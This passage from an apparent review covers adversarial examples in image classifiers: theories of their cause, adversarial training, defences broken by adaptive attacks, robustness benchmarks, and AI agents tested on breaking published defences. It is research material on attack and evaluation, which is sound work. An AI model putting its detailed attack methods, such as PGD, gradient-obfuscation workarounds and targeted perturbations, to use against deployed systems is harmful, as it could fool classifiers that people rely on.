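Shafahi and colleagues themselves call the question in their title ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker and the norm, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. They argue that the complexity of the images affects robustness more than their size does. An MNIST digit enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels has 3,136 values, about as many as the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 photograph, yet the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than those trained on the enlarged digits, with or without adversarial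 training. This fits the theorem, since photographs vary more than digits and should have a lower U, but the researchers could not measure U directly.

The conditions hold for real photographs in one case, where the experimenter creates the distribution by adding Gaussian noise to a photograph. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that errors are as far away as possible when the boundary is flat. So for a boundary of any shape, at least half of the noisy copies must have an error within the distance that Ford and colleagues calculated for flat boundaries. This guarantee does not cover the clean photograph.

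*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also avoids assumptions about photographs. It instead makes assumptions about the network, which is convolutional and untrained, with random weights.

### Features that predict well but break easily

In these theorems, an error is any nearby point with the wrong label, whether or not the perturbation contains evidence for that label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that perturbations often do contain real evidence for the wrong class.

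They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change r to every image:

useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over r of y · f(x + r) ] > 0

Here E stands for the average over the data. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

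Suppose feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Its sign gives the correct class 84% of the time. Feature B averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its sign is correct 98% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 lowers A's accuracy to 79% and B's to 2%. A model trained only for accuracy will rely heavily on B.

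### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class on to the next one in the list.
3. They ran a targeted attack of 100 steps that made the network assign the image to the target class, with a perturbation of L2 length at most 0.5. This is an RMS distortion of about 2.3 brightness steps.
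4. They stored the altered image with the target class as its label. An image that plainly shows a dog might now have the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects, with a limit of 3.

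| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets as labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets set by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The chance level is harder to state for the ImageNet subset, because 118 of its 203 original classes are dog breeds. If the test images keep those proportions, always answering "dog" would score 58%.

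The new network had never seen an image with a label that a person would call correct. A person who studied the same pictures would learn nothing from the random labels, and would learn from the fixed-rule labels to call every dog by the next name in the list. Since the test images are unaltered, the patterns that the network learned from the perturbations must also occur in ordinary images of the target class.

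The design needs targeted attacks. An untargeted attack often ends in a class that resembles the original, so cats would mostly be labeled "dog" and trucks "automobile". The new network could then learn from the visible content of the pictures, and its accuracy would be little evidence about the perturbations. Random targets remove this link between visible content and label. The fixed rule is a stricter test, because learning from the visible content now leads to wrong answers. An untargeted attack might also succeed by only removing evidence for the correct class, without adding evidence for another.

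A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training sets using a network that had been adversarially trained and so should rely less on non-robust features. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and to 5.8%, below chance, with the fixed rule. The network trained under the fixed rule had learned the visible content instead, and it scored 65.5% when the researchers changed the test labels by the same rule.

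The 25.2% is still above chance, so random targets do not completely remove the visible evidence. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis in which Gabriel Goh found that visible features account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets. The 43.7% is therefore more convincing, although it is lower.

### Removing the fragile features

The relabelling experiment shows that non-robust features can teach a network to classify, but not that they cause an ordinary network's vulnerability. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove those features from the training data. They used a network that had been through adversarial training. For each training image, they changed an unrelated image until both images produced nearly the same values in the network's last layer before the output. The changed image keeps the features that this network uses, and any other features are no longer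 related to the label.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. It classified 85.4% of normal test images correctly, and 48.2% when an attacker could make changes of L2 length 0.25. An ordinary network classified only 4.5% correctly under the same attack. A network trained on a set built in the same way from an ordinary network classified 87.7% of normal test images correctly but only 0.8% under attack, so the construction method alone does not produce robustness.

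The image size and training method were ordinary, but the network's robustness changed greatly with the data. This is hard to reconcile with any theory based on high dimensions alone, and it also counts against boundary tilting as a full explanation. If the perturbations reflected only overfitting to one training set, a network trained on them should not do well on new images. However, the filter came from adversarial training, and direct adversarial training gave a much higher accuracy of 82.5% under the same attack.

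### Nakkiran's counterexample

In a published reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran made targeted perturbations that were designed not to transfer to other networks. They fooled the network he made them for, but a new network trained on the perturbed images with the target labels did not learn to classify ordinary images, so these adversarial examples did not contain useful features.

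Ilyas and colleagues accept the counterexample but reply that they never ruled out other causes. They argue that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages networks from using them. They also say the result supports their account. If perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same fragile features, a new network should learn nothing from perturbations that do not transfer.

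The reply is sound, but it narrows the claim in their title. Some adversarial examples exploit features of the data, and others exploit blind spots specific to one network's weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes this division explicit and calls the second group "adversarial bugs".

Ilyas and colleagues also tested their explanation of transfer by training five network designs on the relabelled images from the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network. At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison for targeted attacks, counting a success only when the second network gave the chosen class, and found the same pattern.

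It is less clear what the fragile features are. Ilyas and colleagues describe them as incomprehensible to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless regularities in the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should count as features. It proposes a stricter test, under which a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone if they are as useful as natural features.

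### More features than neurons

Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to the data but did not explain how a network represents fragile features. Researchers who study the inside of networks have proposed an answer called superposition. A layer with 20 neurons can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent 100 features if their directions overlap. This works well as long as few features are active at once.

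Overlap causes interference. If feature i has the direction vᵢ and the activation aᵢ, a later layer that reads out feature j gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum covers all the other features. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and the attacker can raise every activation by at most 0.1. Raising feature j directly adds 0.1 to its readout, while raising the other 50 adds 0.5. This is the arithmetic of the linear account again, but here the overlaps determine which changes help the attacker.

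*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, using very small networks. As superposition formed, these networks became more than three times as vulnerable. The paper drew only tentative conclusions about how far this applies to real networks, since other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and suggested that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their small networks compressed 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstructed them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable. With one kind of attack, the correlation between features per neuron and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training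 reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network, ResNet18, is indirect because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in such a network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. The autoencoder was more accurate on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition. They could not think of another explanation, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this measure has confounds they did not test.

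They also counted active features. In the last group of layers, clean images activated 126 features on average, images altered by FGSM 128, and images altered by a many-step attack 351. FGSM's small effect there is surprising if attacks work by activating many interfering features, although FGSM did raise the count in earlier layers.

### Tests on classifiers

Gorton and Lewis's networks reconstruct their input rather than classify it. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained small classifiers on an artificial task in which the correct class is the one with the most evidence in the input. This let them recompute the correct answer after every perturbation and count an attack only if that answer had not changed. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With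 fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match).

Transfer depended on whether two networks arranged their features the same way. When inputs varied independently, each network learned its own arrangement, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the researchers linked the inputs in pairs, 33% did. Correlations among all the classes forced nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred. Networks can therefore get the same weaknesses from their data, without any copying between them. This may also explain how a new network could learn from the perturbations of Ilyas and colleagues.

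The results for photographs are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and compared how much each attack shifted every class with the shift predicted from the overlaps, leaving out the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The network with two dimensions classified 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten. The account works best for networks that the researchers had forced to use few dimensions. In networks without the narrow layer, strengthening weight decay, which makes a network use fewer dimensions on its own, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

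*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) contradicts the simplest version of the theory, in which adversarial training always reduces superposition. It estimates how many features a layer effectively uses, and finds that adversarial training can raise or lower that number. Training tended to lower it on harder tasks and in narrow networks, and to raise it on easy tasks and in wide networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper ones gained many.

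Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. He gave small networks 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. After adversarial training, the networks had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tried. The set-up almost guarantees this result, because the attacker could make changes up to a tenth the length of the average input. That is roughly 1, or five times the largest value of a weak feature. No network could have protected the weak features, so the experiment illustrates the proposed link but doesn't test it on features that are only somewhat fragile.

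### What people make of the same images

If perturbations contain real evidence for the target class, people might be slightly sensitive to it too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They made perturbations that fooled several networks at once, then showed people the images for a fraction of a second and asked them to choose between two classes. People made more mistakes on the altered images than on the originals or on images with the same perturbation turned upside down, which covers just as much of the picture. In some trials the photograph belonged to neither class, and people chose the attacker's target more than half the time. The perturbations were large by the standards of the field, and the result depends on the short viewing time.

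Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that networks had misclassified, many of them fooling images that look like abstract patterns, and asked which label a machine had given. Given two options, people chose the machine's label much more often than the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that people can often work out why a pattern might suggest a label, but not that they see the object in it.

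Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and ran new experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*. They found that the agreement was much weaker than it had seemed and varied greatly between images. It depended on which images the experimenters selected and which alternative labels they offered, and it disappeared for some standard ways of making adversarial images. The objection is serious because people can choose a label only because it is less absurd than the alternative.

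Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph without a time limit and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if neither did. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when the changes were very small. This is the closest human counterpart to a targeted attack, because the perturbation shifts choices towards a particular class and does not just make the photograph harder to recognise. But the effect is far weaker than a changed label, since a network may call the altered photograph a cat with near certainty while the person still sees what was there before.

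### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

The retraining experiments and the last human study both indicate that a targeted perturbation can contain information about its target. A new network can learn to recognise ordinary images from this information, which also slightly shifts people's choices. The work on superposition is compatible with both findings, because it describes how faint evidence could have a large effect inside a network. Shared data are a cause of transfer in both this account and that of Ilyas and colleagues.

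The concentration theorems fit the evidence less well. They would apply to people's labels as much as to a network's, yet people rarely change their answer when the perturbation is small. They also cannot explain why ordinary training produces a much more robust network after the fragile features are removed from the data. Nakkiran's perturbations fit a purely geometric view better, because they cause errors but contain nothing that a second network can use.

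Researchers also disagree about whether fragility is a property of the feature or of the network. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature non-robust if small changes to the image can reverse its link with the label. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. An experiment could test the two views against each other by changing the overlaps in a full-sized network while keeping its data and features the same, but Gorton and Lewis knew of no method to do this.

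## Defences, and how they are tested

Several of the experiments on the causes of adversarial examples used adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it during training. Szegedy and colleagues tried this in 2013, the same year the term "adversarial example" appeared, mainly to lower the error rate on ordinary digits. They compared it to hard-negative mining, a computer vision method that finds the examples a model gets badly wrong and gives them more weight in training.

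In "Intriguing properties of neural networks", Szegedy and colleagues trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units and mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set, continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. The test error fell below 1.2%. A network of this size reaches 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error improved only when they made adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on them. Changes to the outputs of higher layers seemed to help more than changes to the image. The paper does not report how hard the resulting network was to fool.

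The L-BFGS search was too slow for larger experiments of this kind. FGSM is cheap enough to run at every training step, so Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each ordinary digit and the loss on its altered version:

½ loss(x, y) + ½ loss(x + ε sign(∇ loss(x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports results for a maxout network with 1,600 units per layer instead of the usual 240. Without adversarial training, this network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, the error averaged 0.782% over five runs, about equal to the best earlier result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged.

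The retrained network also had a lower error rate under FGSM, 17.9% compared with 89.4% for the ordinary maxout network, but its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. It misclassified 19.6% of digits altered to fool an ordinary network, slightly above its error rate on digits altered to fool it directly. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so FGSM was probably no longer finding the retrained network's worst errors.

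Goodfellow and colleagues could not confirm that perturbing hidden layers works best. Their units had no upper limit, and the network's internal values grew so large that the perturbations hardly mattered. Szegedy and colleagues used sigmoid units, whose values could not grow in this way.

### The worst case in a linear model

For logistic regression, FGSM produces the worst possible loss exactly. If m stands for y(w·x + b), which is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence, training on this worst case minimises the average of

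log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

This resembles an L1 penalty, a common way to keep weights small, which instead adds a term to the ordinary loss and minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁

The difference is that the weight term is inside the loss in the first formula and outside it in the second. Suppose ε and λ are both 0.25 and ‖w‖₁ is 20, so that the term equals 5 in both formulas:

| m | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Loss with L1 penalty |
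|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 3.05 | 5.13 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.69 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 5.00 |

At m = 10 the attacker cannot change the label, and the worst-case loss is almost zero. The L1 penalty is as large as before. If m stays fixed, a small increase in ‖w‖₁ raises the worst-case loss at a rate of

ε / (1 + exp(m − ε‖w‖₁))

In adversarial training, the loss rises with the L1 norm of the weights at a rate close to ε for an example that the attacker can easily push across the boundary, and close to zero for a safe one. The L1 penalty always rises at the rate λ. Adversarial training therefore stops restraining the weights once the model classifies every example correctly by a wide enough margin. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that if the model cannot do that, adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

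The L1 penalty exaggerates the danger further when there are many classes, because it treats each class's score as if the attacker could change it independently. One perturbation usually cannot exploit the weights of all the classes at once. In the maxout network, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but did not improve it.

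Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks had a better chance than linear models of resisting adversarial examples. A network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays constant around each training image but differs from one image to another, which a linear model cannot do. This does not guarantee that training will find such a function.

### Networks that learned the attack

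In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training to Inception v3, a much larger network, on ImageNet. They altered half of the images in each training batch with a one-step attack. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network did better on the altered images than on the originals:

| Attack used in training and testing | Unaltered images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
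|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

They called this effect "label leaking". FGSM computes its step from the correct label, and the resulting perturbation is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to recognise the label from it. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label. It also disappeared with many-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

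Label leaking explains little of the 2014 result on MNIST. When Kurakin and colleagues retested that network, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 digits.

They recommended testing with a version of FGSM that uses the label the model predicts instead of the correct one. Training with this version barely improved accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16, which was 40.0%, compared with 36.7% for a network without adversarial training. Training on steps towards a random class or the least likely class raised it to about 72%. Targeted attacks were better for training, even though the test counted any wrong label as an error.

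But the 72% was itself misleading, because FGSM takes only one step. Kurakin and colleagues also tested a network trained on steps towards the least likely class against attacks with many steps:

| Attack at ε = 16 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

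A one-step attack tests a single point within the limit ε. The network can learn to classify that point correctly without getting better at the other points within the limit. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step attacks, but this took a lot of computation and didn't help. They suspected that the network might have to be much larger to benefit from this training.

### A maximum inside a minimum

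A year later, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made many-step training work on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They described attack and defence as two parts of one problem:

minimise over the weights: the average of [ the maximum of loss(x + r, y) over all r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the perturbation that maximizes the loss on each image. The trainer solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep this maximum loss small. The formula for logistic regression gives the inner maximum exactly, while FGSM training uses a one-step estimate.

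Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum loss with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is the basic iterative method (many small FGSM steps) started from a random point within the limit. If the true maximum is small enough for an image, no allowed perturbation can change its label. But PGD can miss the true maximum, so a low loss under PGD does not prove that no allowed perturbation can change the label.

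Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images to find out how much it misses. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations, but their final losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do significantly better. Their experiments support this, but a few isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

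For the outer problem, the trainer needs to know how the maximum loss changes with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a trainer using FGSM cannot anticipate how the attacker will respond to new weights, because the sign function has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Danskin's theorem implies that the trainer doesn't need to anticipate this response if the attacker has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. The trainer can then hold the worst perturbation fixed and take an ordinary training step on the altered image. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

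Size mattered a great deal. The smallest MNIST networks learned nothing from PGD training and gave every digit the same label, although they could learn to classify ordinary digits. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made a standard network ten times wider. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training. The accuracy of the PGD-trained networks depended on the attack:

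| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Shorter PGD attack (40 steps on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest attack took 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 100 steps from each of 20 starting points on MNIST. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack by ten percentage points.

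### Defences that hid the gradient

Other researchers tried to stop attacks without adversarial training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine defences from that year's ICLR conference. All nine papers claimed or implied resistance to an attacker with full knowledge, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they gave the attacker no useful gradient but left the model's errors in place. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

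Some of these defences processed the image with an operation that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so the gradient changed from one run to the next. A few passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. The neural networks in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment had shown a similar effect by accident. To get around most of these defences, Athalye and colleagues needed only a rough substitute for the missing gradient, or an average over many random runs.

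| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel value rewritten as a row of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image first | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replacing the image with a more probable one nearby (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

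The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy, in line with the figure they had reported. The defence that scored 30% in the table also included adversarial training, but rewriting the pixels had weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned to resist only a weak attack.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has gone wrong, including one-step attacks beating many-step ones and attackers who don't know the network beating those who do. In the original tests of the 80% defence, images prepared on another model had reduced accuracy to 67%, which should have been a warning. The 19.6% and 17.9% from 2014 show a smaller reversal of the same kind.

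Accuracy should also fall as the perturbation limit ε grows. In Kurakin and colleagues' FGSM results, it rose between ε = 2 and ε = 8. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, although any limit above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same grey.

### The rule of adaptive attacks

Most of the broken defences had resisted the standard attacks of the time. Athalye and colleagues therefore argued that every proposed defence needs an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues made this the central rule of their 2019 guidelines and called any evaluation that does not attempt it "fundamentally flawed". Researchers tuned the existing attacks against existing defences, so the failure of those attacks against a new defence is weak evidence that it works. Carlini and colleagues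 also saw no justification for tests in which the attacker does not know that a defence exists.

A defence fails if an attacker finds even one method that works, so a defender has to show that no method does. Random trials can't replace deliberate attacks as a test, because if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Attackers must also keep to the norm and the ε for which defenders claim robustness, because a break at a larger ε does not refute the claim. But defenders shouldn't limit the attacker's computing time. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

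They also recommend running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if none of them succeeds on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another succeeds on images 21 to 50. Accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but 50% when both are counted.

### How the test became standard

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and ε. Researchers usually measure it as Goodfellow and colleagues did in their 2014 experiments, by fixing a max-norm limit in advance (ε = 0.25 in that work on MNIST) and counting any wrong label as an error. Kurakin and colleagues also used the max norm on ImageNet and reported results at several limits between 2 and 16 brightness steps. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested mainly at one limit per dataset, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Later papers adopted these limits,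 and Carlini, Rando and colleagues called them standard values in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025).

A common ε did not make results comparable, because researchers still chose and tuned their own attacks. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein addressed this with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. Two are versions of PGD that maximise different losses and adjust their step sizes automatically. The third searches for the nearest misclassified input. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so it still works when the gradients are useless. According to Talluri's *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published defences and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

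*RobustBench* (2020) describes a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The leaderboard began with more than 120 evaluations. It uses L∞ limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, with a separate CIFAR-10 ranking for an L2 limit of 0.5. Because a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to each new defence, the leaderboard also includes results from adaptive attacks by outside researchers.

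The max norm and the particular values of ε are conventions that make a claim easy to test, but a model that does well under them may still fail against changes that real attackers make.

### What it means to count any error

The leaderboard still counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker. This is stricter for the defender, because causing a chosen error is never easier than causing any error. The true robust accuracy is therefore a lower limit on how often a model withstands a targeted attack.

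Robust accuracy measures how often a model resists attack, but not which errors an attacker can cause when it fails. Suppose two models each resist every attack on 60 of 100 photographs. On the other 40, an attacker can only make the first model confuse one breed of dog with another, but can make the second give any label. Both have a robust accuracy of 60%, although the first would be much safer against someone who wants a dog classified as an airplane.

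Athalye and colleagues used random targets on ImageNet for this reason. In their view, attacks should be shown to meet the harder standard of producing chosen labels, and defences the harder standard of resisting errors of any kind. The standard for defences can be stricter than necessary. Carlini and colleagues point out that a malware detector's owner may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless.

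A targeted attack can cause more errors than an untargeted one, even when any error counts as a success. Kurakin and colleagues had shown this with many-step attacks on ImageNet. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, a 40-step targeted attack reduced accuracy to 92.7%, slightly below the 93.2% left by an untargeted attack of the same length. A defender who runs only untargeted attacks can therefore overestimate a model's robustness.

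### Robust accuracy in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled the results for all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard in July 2026. These were the most robust in each ranking:

| Images | Limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | max norm, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | max norm, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
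| ImageNet | max norm, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under attack has risen by almost 30 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8%, even though the newer figure comes from a harder test. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting models.

All four models in the table use *MeanSparse* (2024), which is added to networks after adversarial training. It blocks small deviations of the network's internal values from their average. Within the blocked range its output is constant, so the gradient there is zero. This makes it especially important to test these models with attacks that don't depend on the exact gradient, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

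The rankings are approximate, even though accuracy is reported to a decimal place. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the model of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, although its robust accuracy, about 73.7%, is below the best figure in Bunzel's list. The paper tested models on a quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its results were about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's.

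Some of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 are not failures to resist an attack. The best model misclassifies 6.4% of the images before anyone alters them. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that, for their own model, the attack changes the correct label of about 7% of the images. If the same is true of the newer model, a perfect score at 8/255 is neither possible nor desirable.

Robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, which is 5.9 and 12.2 percentage points higher than the most robust models. These gaps also reflect differences in design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is approximate because more than half of its comparisons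 used only a similar design.

In the early experiments, adversarial training lowered the error rate on ordinary digits, but Kurakin and colleagues saw a slight loss of accuracy on ImageNet. They suggested that adversarial training restrains a network much as weight decay does, which helps a network that overfits a small dataset but hurts one that already fits a large dataset poorly. The early experiments also used much weaker attacks during training, which were easier for the network to learn to resist.

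### Recent failures of evaluation

Unreliable tests continued after the 2018 review, and Talluri describes several cases. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to remove perturbations before the image reaches the classifier. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues found that its apparent robustness collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled the generator's randomness often enough. Another group independently confirmed this. The earlier tests contained both of the mistakes Athalye and colleagues had warned about.

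Adversarial training can also have this problem. TRADES is a widely used version that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack. Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that certain settings of TRADES mask the gradient and inflate the measured robustness. AutoAttack can also be too weak a test. Guo and colleagues designed an attack for networks in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient, and it was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models.

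A mathematical guarantee of robustness makes it unnecessary to try every attack, but the software that checks the guarantee can contain errors. He et al. tested programs that verify the robustness of neural networks and found bugs in three established ones.

### Agents that attack published defences

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and researchers rarely publish an attack that breaks only one defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this work. They started from more than 600,000 papers and found 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code did not run even after several hours of effort, often because it depended on outdated software. This left 51 working versions of defences from 46 papers. The failures matter in themselves, because a defence is hard to retest when its code no longer runs.

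Another 24 defences came from a course on evaluating robustness, whose teachers had rewritten them to be easy to analyse. An agent succeeded if it stayed within the standard limits and reduced a defence's accuracy to less than half its normal value, with any wrong label counted as an error.

| Model behind the agent | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 | 6 of 51 |
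| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 | 11 of 51 |

The paper also gives 9 of 51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one place. The agent that did better on research code reduced the average accuracy across the 51 defences from 85.8% to 63.5%. A successful attack in this benchmark does not conclusively show that a defence fails, because some of the versions were simplified or used poor settings.

Much of the difficulty was in getting the software to work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained a gradient for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The two models date from 2024 and early 2025. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so these success rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

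The agents also struggled when a defence obfuscated its gradients. If their first attack failed, they never managed to correct it, although Athalye and colleagues had published several ways to do so in 2018. This problem was unrelated to old code. Giving an agent the paper that described a successful attack on the defence did not significantly improve its results.

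## Printed images, deployed systems and real attackers

In most of the image experiments described so far, the attacker edits the exact numbers the model receives. Someone who wants to fool a camera can change only what is in front of it, and the printer, lighting, distance and lens then alter the perturbation before it reaches the model. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues systematically tested whether adversarial examples still work after these changes.

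### Through a printer and a phone camera

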